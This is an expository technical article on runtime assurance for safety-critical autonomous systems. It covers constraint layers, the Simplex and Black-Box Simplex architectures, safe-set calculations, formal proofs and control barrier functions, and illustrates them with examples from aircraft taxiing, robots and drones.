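# Certified runtime constraint layers and staged operating authority in safety-critical autonomous systems

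## Why autonomous systems are bounded at run time

Runtime assurance is the practice of keeping a machine safe by monitoring it and intervening while it operates, in addition to verifying its design beforehand. Engineers in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and rail use it when they want to use a controller whose behaviour they cannot fully verify, such as a person, a very complicated program or a model trained on data. They place a simpler, better understood component between the controller and the machinery, and this component can overrule the controller. Regulators and operators also limit where and under what conditions the system may operate, and they loosen these limits as evidence accumulates.

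### A network that steers by camera

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network estimates from each image the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A hand-coded program turns these estimates into a steering command. Networks for this job are large. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

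In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off course. It passed if it came within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stayed there for the rest of a 30-second run. In late morning it nearly always passed. Over about 4,000 runs across the whole day, it passed in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. These results show how far performance can fall outside favourable conditions, but they are not a forecast of accidents, because many of the starts were harsher than ordinary taxiing.

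Some causes, such as the dim light of early morning, were easy to guess. The aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture on clear afternoons, was a less obvious cause. When the team turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. About 1,450 metres down the runway, where a second runway crosses and hides the painted markings, the aircraft veered off. The team then repeated the failed runs, giving the steering program the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run passed, so the fault lay with the network.

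Retraining on more varied images helped a good deal. One new version passed in 83% of runs and left the runway in only 0.6%. It still could not handle the intersection, and the team went on to build a training set with more such cases. This is sensible engineering, but it has no obvious end, because nobody had thought to write a requirement about the aircraft's shadow and there is no list of similar surprises.

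Darren Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, took a different approach to the same Boeing problem. His design, presented in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), surrounds the network with conventional software because the network may still behave unexpectedly. That software estimates the aircraft's position from GPS, inertial sensors, and the camera picture, which it processes with ordinary edge detection. It uses the estimate with the highest confidence, predicts where the aircraft will come to rest, and commands it to slow or halt if that point is off the runway. For the demonstration, Cofer's team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning pictures, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitoring software intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These few staged runs show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would.

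The aircraft uses GPS to check the network rather than to steer, presumably because checking is easier. The monitor only has to establish that the aircraft will not leave the runway, and if its own estimate becomes uncertain, it can stop the aircraft, which is acceptable on the ground. Cofer leaves open the harder problem of whether designers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the component they guard.

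### What civil aviation demands

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four terms that recur in this field. Verification establishes whether a system meets its requirements, and validation establishes whether it meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system works as intended. Certification determines whether the system conforms to the criteria for its class.

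For airliners, those criteria require a failure that could cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from how people designed and checked the system, because they cannot fly it long enough to show that such failures are that rare.

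A component's design assurance level sets how rigorously developers must build and verify it, based on how severe its failure would be. The levels run from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, for components whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers meet a level by doing the required work and keeping the required records, not by measuring a failure rate, so a Level A program does not come with a proof that it will fail less than once in a billion hours.

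Software certification follows DO-178C, a guidance document that both American and European regulators accept. Developers must show that the program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, derive tests from the requirements, and then measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the tests ran. Structural coverage is the main defence against unintended functions, because if some code never ran, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

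Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the method fails at nearly every step when applied to a learned model. Because the model learns its behaviour from examples, much of what it is meant to do is never written down as a requirement. Engineers cannot trace its numerical weights to a purpose. And because every neuron helps process every input, a single test can yield 100% structural coverage, which makes the measure worthless. A trained network responds consistently rather than randomly to similar inputs, but it relies on correlations in its training data. In TaxiNet's case, those correlations held in the morning and broke down when the shadow appeared. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, also acknowledges that developers may find such behaviour hard to describe fully through requirements.

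Regulators have so far kept learned models out of the most safety-critical functions. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines a draft standard for machine learning in aviation. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C. The two bodies were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA's first rules on AI were still a proposal in September.

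Designers have no settled way to certify a learned model at the level required when its failure could kill someone, so they have to certify something else instead. Aviation already had a precedent in conventional software. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes flight guidance software too complex for its makers to certify above Level C. Its commands nevertheless steered a Level A autopilot, and the flight control system as a whole had to reach Level A. Sha's other example is an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump must be safe whatever the patient does.

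### The parts and their names

In the usual arrangement, sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its position, speed or temperature, and send their readings along two branches. One branch leads to the primary controller, which is the human, program or learned model that normally commands the system. The other leads to a safety monitor, which determines whether the system is about to leave the region where it can still be kept safe, and to a backup controller, which is a simpler controller or a fixed manoeuvre. The two branches meet at a switch, which passes the primary controller's command unless the monitor detects a problem, in which case it passes the backup's. The selected command goes to the actuators, the motors, valves or brakes that do the physical work.

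The monitor, backup controller and switch together form the constraint layer, and every command must pass through it to reach the actuators. In Cofer's design, the backup does little more than brake, and the fallback action, which is what the system does once normal operation stops, is to halt on the runway. The standards literature often uses "complex function" for the primary controller and "recovery function" for the backup. Some layers have no switch and instead adjust the command gradually. Hobbs and colleagues give a definition that covers both kinds. The layer takes the current state *x* and the desired command *u*<sub>des</sub> and produces an actual command *u*<sub>act</sub>, which must keep the system safe and should be as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as safety allows.

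The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety limit. The safe set, which lies inside it, contains the states from which the system can keep within those limits for all future time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because the driver can no longer avoid hitting it. For a car with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the constraint set includes every state in which the distance to the wall is above zero, whereas the safe set requires a distance greater than *v*²/2*a*. At 100 miles per hour and braking of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is about 125 metres, so a monitor that intervened only at the limit would act too late.

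A monitor that acts too early also causes problems. An unnecessary intervention is called a nuisance activation, and an aircraft that stops on an active runway for no reason is a hazard to others. Cofer's design therefore has a "slow" command before "halt". At lower speed, the aircraft needs less room to stop, and the network and the monitors have more time to improve their estimates.

This scheme is attractive because the argument for safety does not depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the layer becomes no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when they replace that controller. They also warn that the layer is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. The safety argument also depends on the layer and its sensors working correctly. If one bad sensor feeds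 both the primary controller and the monitor, it can mislead both at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several protections that looked independent. Cofer's GPS and inertial monitors guard against this because they do not rely on the camera. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a layout that also provides for a fault in the constraint layer itself. The layer signals the fault to the component that selects between commands, and a human safety pilot, who watches the aircraft throughout, can take control at any time.

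### Limiting commands and limiting authority

The constraint layer acts from moment to moment, but operating authority determines whether the system should be on the runway that day. Operating authority covers the actions a system may take without prior human approval and the conditions in which it may take them. People, usually at a regulator or an operator, set this authority and revise it over months or years.

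TaxiNet could have both a constraint layer and staged operating authority. The constraint layer would brake when the aircraft drifted. Separately, a regulator could approve the system only for late mornings on a runway that no other runway crosses, then extend the hours once someone had shown that the system could handle shadows. Europe already does something similar for unmanned aircraft. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a category of operation whose requirements scale with the risk of the mission, and they list possible limits on the operation's area, duration, altitude and speed, and on the aircraft's size and weight.

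The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a similar line on what a learned model may do. Its policy, by Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, is to begin with narrow functions whose failure matters little and expand as confidence grows. An early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot remains free to ignore it, so it rates only Level D, and Collins and the FAA could work out what evidence a neural network should supply without putting a flight at much risk. EASA sorts systems by their relation to the human user, from Level 0, where AI processes information with no link to decisions, up to Level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. (These levels run upwards with autonomy and have nothing to do with design assurance levels.)

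The two controls depend on each other. A constraint layer can enforce a boundary that a regulator has drawn, for instance by turning a drone back at the edge of its permitted area. The grant of authority, in turn, has to exclude conditions in which no monitor can detect a failure or no backup can recover from it. The two controls also fail for different reasons. A constraint layer fails when its sensor readings are wrong or its designers have misplaced the boundary of the safe set. A grant of authority fails when the evidence behind it came from conditions unlike the new ones. For example, a thousand late mornings of faultless operation would not have shown how TaxiNet would perform at three in the afternoon.

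### From interlocks to a standard

Simple devices were used to block certain actions by a complicated operator long before software existed. In nineteenth-century railway signal boxes, metal bars connected the levers so that a signalman who had set one route could not physically pull the lever for a conflicting one. The interlock blocked a short list of combinations without any information about the timetable, and left everything else to the signalman.

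Software engineers developed a related technique in the 1970s called the recovery block, which checks a program's output before anything uses it and runs an alternative program if the check fails. Sha gives the example of sorting a list with two programs, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast one that they haven't. The fast program can rearrange the items, but a verified wrapper prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the check fails or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person did the sorting in its place.

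Controlling a physical machine is harder, because often nobody can say whether a given steering command is correct. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, answered that it is enough to determine whether the simple controller could still stabilise the resulting state. If the command might lead to instability, the system rejects it; otherwise, the system accepts it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Seto and others were already calling this the Simplex architecture in 1998, and Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) set it in an aerospace context. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, described it more generally as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

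Sha's favourite working example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one could handle. The secondary controller was "simple" in the sense that it was mature and well understood. Confidence in it came as much from decades of flying as from analysis, and a designer who writes a new backup controller for a new machine has no such flight record.

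In 2013 researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the approach run time assurance, and by 2016 others were proposing it as a way to certify cheap autopilots for light aircraft. The first standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-17), followed in 2017. It starts from the premise that conventional software assurance is too challenging for complex functions, and gives manufacturers a way to show a regulator that a runtime assurance architecture keeps such functions within bounds. Cofer described a larger ambition, in which the FAA would come to accept monitors built to the standard, and manufacturers could then keep improving the complex function and aircraft could be put to new uses without recertifying the vehicle each time.

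Sha's division of labour has stayed largely the same with the move to learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still pairs a high-performance learned controller with a verified safe one. The safe controller has only to maintain or recover safety and need not match the learned controller's abilities.

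## Switching to a verified backup controller

Under Sha's Simplex architecture, the primary controller keeps command only while the backup could still recover the machine, so the switching rule depends on knowing which states the backup can recover from. A second copy of the primary controller would make a poor backup because it would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites such shared faults, which are common in learned components, as the reason for pairing controllers that work in different ways.

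### Safe sets and the approach to a wall

Engineers define the constraint set by writing each safety limit as a function of the machine's state that must not fall below zero. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the function is their separation in metres minus 30.

The machine must also stay within those limits in future, so a safe set must lie wholly within the constraint set and be forward invariant. A set *C* is forward invariant if a machine that starts inside it never leaves, that is, if *x*(*t*₀) ∈ *C* implies *x*(*t*) ∈ *C* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the machine and its controller, so a backup that brakes gently has a smaller safe set than one that brakes hard. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any permitted commands could achieve.

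Hobbs and colleagues work out the viability kernel for a vehicle approaching a wall at position 0. Its position *x* is negative, its speed towards the wall is *v*, and its controller chooses an acceleration *u* between −1 and 1. The constraint set is simply *x* ≤ 0. The backup brakes as hard as it can, at *u* = −1, and needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop. The vehicle is safe if that distance is no greater than the distance to the wall, −*x*. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives, for *v* above 0,

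*h* = −2*x* − *v*² ≥ 0.

A vehicle that is standing still or moving away is safe anywhere short of the wall.

At *x* = −50 and *v* = 9, *h* is 100 − 81 = 19. The vehicle can stop in 40.5 units, which leaves 9.5 to spare, half of *h*. At the same position and *v* = 11, *h* is 100 − 121 = −21. The vehicle needs 60.5 units to stop but has only 50, so even with full braking it hits the wall at a speed of about 4.6. Both states are in the constraint set, but only the slower one is in the safe set.

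The rate of change of *h* is −2*v*(1 + *u*). Under full braking this is zero, so the set is forward invariant under the backup. For example, a vehicle that begins full braking with *h* = 19 still has *h* = 19 just before it stops. With any weaker braking *h* falls, and it falls fastest under full acceleration.

### One control cycle

A computer reads its sensors and issues commands at intervals, and the vehicle keeps moving in between. Suppose the interval is one second and the primary controller commands full acceleration from *x* = −50 and *v* = 9. A monitor that tested only the present state would find *h* = 19 and allow the command. By the monitor's next reading, the vehicle is at *x* = −40.5 with *v* = 10, *h* is −19, and a collision is already unavoidable.

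The monitor must therefore act a cycle early, by testing the state that the command would produce. The basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give for Simplex does this in every cycle:

1. The constraint layer reads the current state and the primary controller's command.
2. It uses a model of the machine to predict the state at the end of the cycle if that command goes through.
3. The monitor tests whether the predicted state is in the safe set.
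4. If it is, the switch passes the primary controller's command to the actuators. If not, it passes the backup's.
5. In the next cycle the layer repeats the test, and if the backup is in command it also applies whatever rule governs the return of control.

Safety follows by induction. The vehicle starts in the safe set. Every accepted command keeps it in the set, and every backup command does too, because the set is forward invariant under the backup controller. The vehicle therefore never leaves the set, whatever the primary controller commands.

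With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the first burst of acceleration lowers *h* from 19 to about 15.4. The monitor accepts this burst and the next four. After half a second, *v* is 9.5 and *h* is 0.5. A sixth burst would lower *h* to about −3.3, so the backup brakes. If the backup then keeps control, the vehicle stops 0.25 units from the wall. With the one-second cycle, the monitor would have rejected the first acceleration, and the vehicle would have stopped 9.5 units from the wall. A slow monitor that looks ahead is still safe, but it restricts the primary controller more.

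Designers usually add a buffer by switching while *h* is still slightly positive, at some small value ε. Hobbs and colleagues describe such a rule, but the inequality in their equation 23 is reversed. As printed, the backup takes over when *h* ≥ ε, so it would control the system throughout the interior of the safe set, and the primary controller would control it at the boundary. They explain that the backup should act near the boundary, so the condition should be *h* ≤ ε. Equation 24, the corresponding rule for simulated trajectories, has the same error.

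### Computing the safe set in advance or during operation

The wall example has a formula for the safe set, but most machines do not. In the explicit approach, engineers compute a safe set before the machine enters service and store it, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state is inside it. The calculation is often slow and usually yields a set smaller than the true one, which makes the monitor intervene sooner than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, computed safe sets for a small wheeled robot following a path. The robot's state had only two variables, its sideways distance from the path and its heading error, yet the calculation for one setting of one backup controller took a laptop 100 minutes. The work grows steeply with the number of variables and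 can become impossible for complex machines.

The implicit approach avoids that calculation by simulating the backup during operation. The monitor predicts the state after the primary controller's command, then simulates what the backup would do from there. It accepts the command if the simulated trajectory stays in the constraint set and ends in a backup set, a small region that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. For the wall, the backup set is every position short of it at which the vehicle is stationary or moving away. From *x* = −50 and *v* = 9, the simulated vehicle brakes for nine seconds and ends at −9.5, which gives the same result as the formula.

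Backup sets often come from common knowledge about the machine. A drone can hover, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can coast without thrust on an ellipse around its target. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), which concerns formation flight over cities, builds each candidate plan so that the aircraft follows its normal trajectory until a specified switch time, then follows the backup controller indefinitely.

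Simulation is easy to adapt when conditions change because engineers can update the model's parameters without recomputing a whole set. But the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs, and the computer checks only a finite number of points along the trajectory, so it can miss a brief violation between two of them. A larger backup set shortens the simulation, so designers can shift computation between design time and operation to suit the computing power available.

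As a compromise, Jäger and colleagues compute a separate safe set in advance for each range of path curvature. During operation, the monitor requires the state to lie in every set that matches the upcoming bends. The resulting region is at least as large as one that must account for every possible bend. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

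### When the model is wrong

Both approaches predict the future with a model, and Jäger and colleagues measured what happens when that model is incomplete. Their robot, designed to deliver parcels along pavements, had to stay within 1 metre of its path. To create a fault, they reversed the primary controller's steering. The backup, a conventional path-following program, then had to bring the robot back.

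In a simulation that used the same equations as the safe sets, looking one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the same look-ahead led to worst-case deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres, depending on the set-up. Looking ten cycles ahead kept the robot within the limit when it had a single backup, but not in every test when it could switch between two. Only fifteen cycles (0.75 seconds) was safe in every configuration, with a largest deviation of under 0.69 metres.

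The equations assumed that the robot could change its speed and turning rate instantly and that its wheels never slipped. The 4,000 simulated runs used the same assumptions, so they could confirm the switching logic but could not expose the error. The figure of 0.75 seconds came from trial, with roughly five to ten injected faults planned for each set-up, and no proof supports it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and motor delay in the advance calculation, which would replace this tuning with a derived margin. Until then, a designer has to use a longer look-ahead for safety and accept earlier interventions.

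### Handing control back

An unlatched layer returns control to the primary controller as soon as the monitor's test passes again, which can cause repeated switching between the primary and the backup. In the wall example with the 0.1-second cycle, the backup starts braking at a speed of 9.5. Once the speed has dropped to 1.2, a burst of acceleration passes the test and the primary controller regains control for one cycle. The vehicle eventually stays within a hundredth of a unit of the wall, alternating 0.2 seconds of full acceleration with 0.2 seconds of full reverse. It never collides, but the ride would be very uncomfortable.

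Engineers call rapid switching between the primary and backup controllers chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is to use control barrier functions, which adjust commands gradually instead of switching. Another is a latched layer, which keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. That condition may be a fixed time, a particular position, a restarted computer or a human operator's decision. Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-avoidance system on F-16 fighters, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear.

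Hysteresis, a related method, sets the threshold for returning control well inside the threshold for taking it away. Jäger and colleagues' robot gives control back only after it enters a small region around the correct path. Varying that inner threshold between 80% and 100% of its full value had no systematic effect on the robot's deviation, apparently because the two thresholds were already far apart.

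Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable, which is a more serious problem than wear. This can happen even when each controller would be stable alone. Delays in passing data between the controllers can have the same effect, so designers have to measure and allow for them. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network in one isolated section of a computer chip, and the monitor, backup, sensing and actuation in another. If the network's output arrives too late, the layer can switch to the backup.

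Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and then give control back, from reversionary controllers, which keep control and finish the job with lower performance. A reversionary controller therefore has to be able to do everything the rest of the mission requires, whereas a recovery controller can be a single manoeuvre.

### Several layers and several backups

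A machine may need protection at more than one level. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with four nested constraint layers. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the next checks the guidance commands, the third checks the waypoints, and the outermost checks the allocation of tasks. Each layer has its own monitor and backup.

A switch in one layer can change the conditions that another layer relies on. Phan, Yang and colleagues address this problem in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* by giving each component a contract stating what it guarantees about its output if its inputs meet certain conditions. The layers coordinate their switching so that the contracts continue to hold. The team proved that a ground rover built this way would never run out of power or hit a stationary obstacle.

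Backups at the same level can conflict more directly. Suppose an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly. One backup would pull up and another would turn back. A modular design can rank the dangers as a pilot would and deal with the most urgent first, but the aircraft may then cross the geofence while avoiding the ground. An integrated design searches for one manoeuvre that satisfies both limits. Hobbs and colleagues judge that this gives better results but greatly increases cost and development time. The modular design is cheaper to extend and its parts are easier to verify individually, but it depends more on the component that chooses among them.

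Several backups can also help with a single danger. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot a slow backup, which could recover it from more states, and a fast one, which returned it to the path sooner. Recovery could begin with the slow controller and switch to the fast one partway. In the matched simulation, this let the primary controller stray an average of 0.44 metres before the layer intervened, compared with 0.41 for the slow backup alone. That gain was too small to justify the failures on the real robot, where the combination with the ten-cycle look-ahead broke the 1-metre limit on two of the three tracks, reaching 1.04 and 1.11 metres. Either backup alone stayed within the limit. The team traced the violations to direct switches to the fast backup during a recovery.

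Designers may have better reasons to accept the complication where an unnecessary stop would end a mission. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes satellites with a graded set of interventions and backups, intended to keep each spacecraft working within its safety limits. Other designs add monitors for the constraint layer. A failure monitor stops the layer from acting on a dead sensor or outdated readings, and an interlock monitor blocks manoeuvres that would cause damage, for instance while a robot is attached to another machine.

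Each added component can fail, and someone has to certify it. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can exhaustively verify the primary controller.

### Black-Box Simplex

Simplex requires the backup controller to be verified instead of the main one, but for many nonlinear machines even the backup is too hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. Both controllers can be unverified, and even wrong, but the component that checks their plans must be correct.

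In each cycle, the primary controller proposes a single command, and the backup controller extends it into a sequence meant to end in a safe state. A decision module simulates the sequence on a model of the machine. It accepts the sequence only if the machine stays within its limits throughout and would continue to do so if the last command were repeated forever. The module then stores the accepted sequence and sends its first command, which is the primary controller's, to the actuators. If the sequence fails the test, the backup controller crashes, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier, so the machine always has a checked plan even if the backup controller is unreliable.

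Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. Under the safety theorem, the machine stays within its limits whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected everything would meet that standard without being useful, so the transparency theorem gives conditions under which the primary controller's commands are always carried out. A safe continuation must exist after each command, the planner must always find one, and the module must accept every safe sequence. Real planners and modules do not fully meet these conditions, so how often the layer interferes has to be measured by experiment.

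The team tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. As the planner, they used neural networks that reproduce a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in compressed form. The system's designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, and it sometimes failed when the team applied it to larger groups. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

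| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft result is an improvement, although it looks worse, because the aircraft flew much closer to their intended straight lines with Black-Box Simplex than with the networks alone, which had forced wide detours. The fifteen aircraft circled one another as if on a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to do so. In a separate test with twelve simulated robots, the module rejected ten proposed sequences, and every robot still reached its target without a collision.

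These aircraft flew in a deterministic simulation without gusts or sensor errors, so a margin of half a foot over the limit would not be enough in real flight. To allow for such disturbances, the module has to compute every state the machine might reach. This computation took about two milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear dynamics, but Mehmood and colleagues consider it currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

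Computing time matters even without disturbances. The team's laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, a single processor handling fifteen aircraft can simulate about seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision period, far less than the time needed to cross the circle. If a check runs out of time, the aircraft follow the stored plan, so a slow computer makes the layer more intrusive but not unsafe.

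### NASA's formal proof

Arguments about switching are easy to get subtly wrong, as the reversed inequality in equation 23 shows. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, therefore proved the safety of Simplex in PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Their work at NASA's Langley Research Center covers a monitor that takes readings at most τ seconds apart, and so may not notice a problem instantly.

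The proof concerns a safety property *S*, a monitoring condition *M* that allows the primary controller to stay in command, and a handover condition *G* from which the backup can cope. An engineer who wants to apply it to a particular machine has to prove three things:

- At the start, *S* is true, and so is either *M* or *G*.
- From any safe state, the primary controller under monitoring keeps *S* true, and if *M* has become false when it stops, *G* is true.
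- From any state where *G* is true, the backup keeps *S* true for as long as it runs.

*S* is therefore always true, and the engineer never has to describe the primary controller in full. In the worked example, another vehicle approaching a wall, the primary controller can be any function that commands an acceleration no greater than a limit *A*. The vehicle starts from rest and may travel a distance *L*. The handover condition requires that it has covered no more than half of *L* and is moving no faster than √(*AL*), since braking at *A* from that speed takes the other half. To complete the proof, the team also had to work out how long the monitor could wait between readings. Their limit is √(*L*/*A*), the time the vehicle needs to cover half the distance from rest at full acceleration.

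In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues extend the method to drones and to the return of control. The backup has its own monitoring condition, and the engineer must prove that *M* is true whenever this condition ends. The primary controller therefore cannot regain command in a state that the monitor would immediately reject. A further rule shows that some possible run returns the system to *M* after *M* becomes false, but not that every run does.

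One of their examples shows how the interval between sensor readings, τ, affects the size of the buffer. Two drones fly towards each other along a street, each at up to *V*, and one must move sideways by a distance *D* before they meet. If its sideways acceleration is *A*, this takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, during which the gap closes at up to 2*V*. The primary controller may therefore stay in command only while the gap is more than *D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)). With *V* at 20 metres per second, *D* at 50 metres and *A* at 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 250 metres if the monitor reads its sensors continuously and 270 metres if it reads them every half second.

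These proofs assume that the sensor readings are accurate, the switch is reliable and the backup can always brake or turn. They apply to a mathematical description of the system, which the software on the aircraft still has to match. Slagel and colleagues set aside the difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industry and leave designs with more than one backup to future work. The proofs also assume that the equations of motion are correct. A proof based on the equations that Jäger and colleagues wrote for their robot could have been just as rigorous, but with a look-ahead of one cycle the real robot would still have strayed more than five metres from its path.

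## Adjusting unsafe commands continuously

Besides causing chatter, the all-or-nothing switch in a Simplex layer reduces performance. For example, a backup that turns an aircraft away from a geofence ends any task that requires flying along it. Another kind of constraint layer, the safety filter, changes the command only as much as safety requires. In every cycle, it computes which commands are safe and sends the actuators the one closest to the primary controller's command.

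### The barrier condition

The filter uses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. To keep the machine inside, it would be enough to stop *h* from falling whenever it reaches zero, but such a rule would do nothing until the last instant and then act all at once. The filter therefore limits how fast *h* may fall everywhere in the safe set, and the limit tightens as *h* shrinks:

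*dh/dt* ≥ −α*h*.

The designer chooses a positive number α. If the condition always holds, *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e<sup>−α*t*</sup>, which never reaches zero. With α = 1, *h* can fall by at most 63% in a second.

In the wall example, *h* = −2*x* − *v*² and its rate of change is −2*v*(1 + *u*). Substituting these into the condition gives, for a vehicle moving towards the wall,

*u* ≤ α*h*/(2*v*) − 1.

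At *x* = −50 and *v* = 9, *h* is 19. With α = 1 the limit is 19/18 − 1, or about 0.06, so the filter reduces a request for full acceleration (*u* = 1) to 0.06. It leaves requests to coast or brake unchanged. If the primary controller keeps requesting full acceleration, the filter is braking at 0.60 after one second, 0.84 after two and 0.93 after three. At *h* = 0 the limit is −1, so the filter allows only full braking.

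The choice of α determines how the vehicle approaches the edge. At *x* = −50 and *v* = 9, the filter would still allow full acceleration with α = 2 but would already require braking at 0.47 with α = 0.5. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a designer has to choose between a gradual response that begins far from the edge and an abrupt one that begins close to it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a larger safe set can make a filter less restrictive, but that how often the filter intervenes also depends on its design and on the form of *h*.

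A computer holds each command for a full cycle, so it needs a version of the condition that covers the cycle. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a version that requires *h* at the next step to be at least (1 − γ) times its present value, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. At γ = 1, the rule requires only that the next state be in the safe set, which is the test a Simplex monitor applies.

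### The closest permitted command

The filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. Among the commands *u* that the actuators can carry out, it finds the one that minimises

‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² subject to *dh/dt* ≥ −α*h*.

With one actuator, this caps the command, as in the wall example, but with several the filter may have to change more than one command. For most vehicle models, *dh/dt* depends linearly on the command, so the boundary between permitted and forbidden commands is flat. Finding the permitted command nearest to the original is then a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Which command is nearest depends on the units the designer chooses, because they determine how much roll counts as much as a given amount of pull.

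Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on the wall example. The vehicle started from rest 1.75 units from the wall, and the primary controller requested full acceleration throughout. The filter responded more gradually than the switch, but it left the primary controller a little less room. It kept the vehicle slightly further inside the safe set because the barrier condition restricts commands before the vehicle reaches the edge.

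### When no command is permitted

A function *h* is a control barrier function only if, from every state in the safe set, the actuators can produce at least one command that satisfies the condition. The *h* in the wall example qualifies because full braking holds it constant, but other plausible choices of *h* do not qualify.

Suppose a designer used the distance to the wall, −*x*, as *h*. Its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain *u*, so the condition does not constrain the command. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan) describes a common repair, which is to add a multiple of the rate of change to the function. This could give −*x* − *v*, which requires the vehicle to stay at least one second's travel from the wall. The new function's rate of change contains *u*, but the function does not account for how hard the vehicle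 can brake. At *x* = −50 and *v* = 11 a collision is already unavoidable, yet with α = 1 the condition permits full acceleration. For a vehicle 3 units from the wall and moving at 3, it requires braking at 3, three times the maximum.

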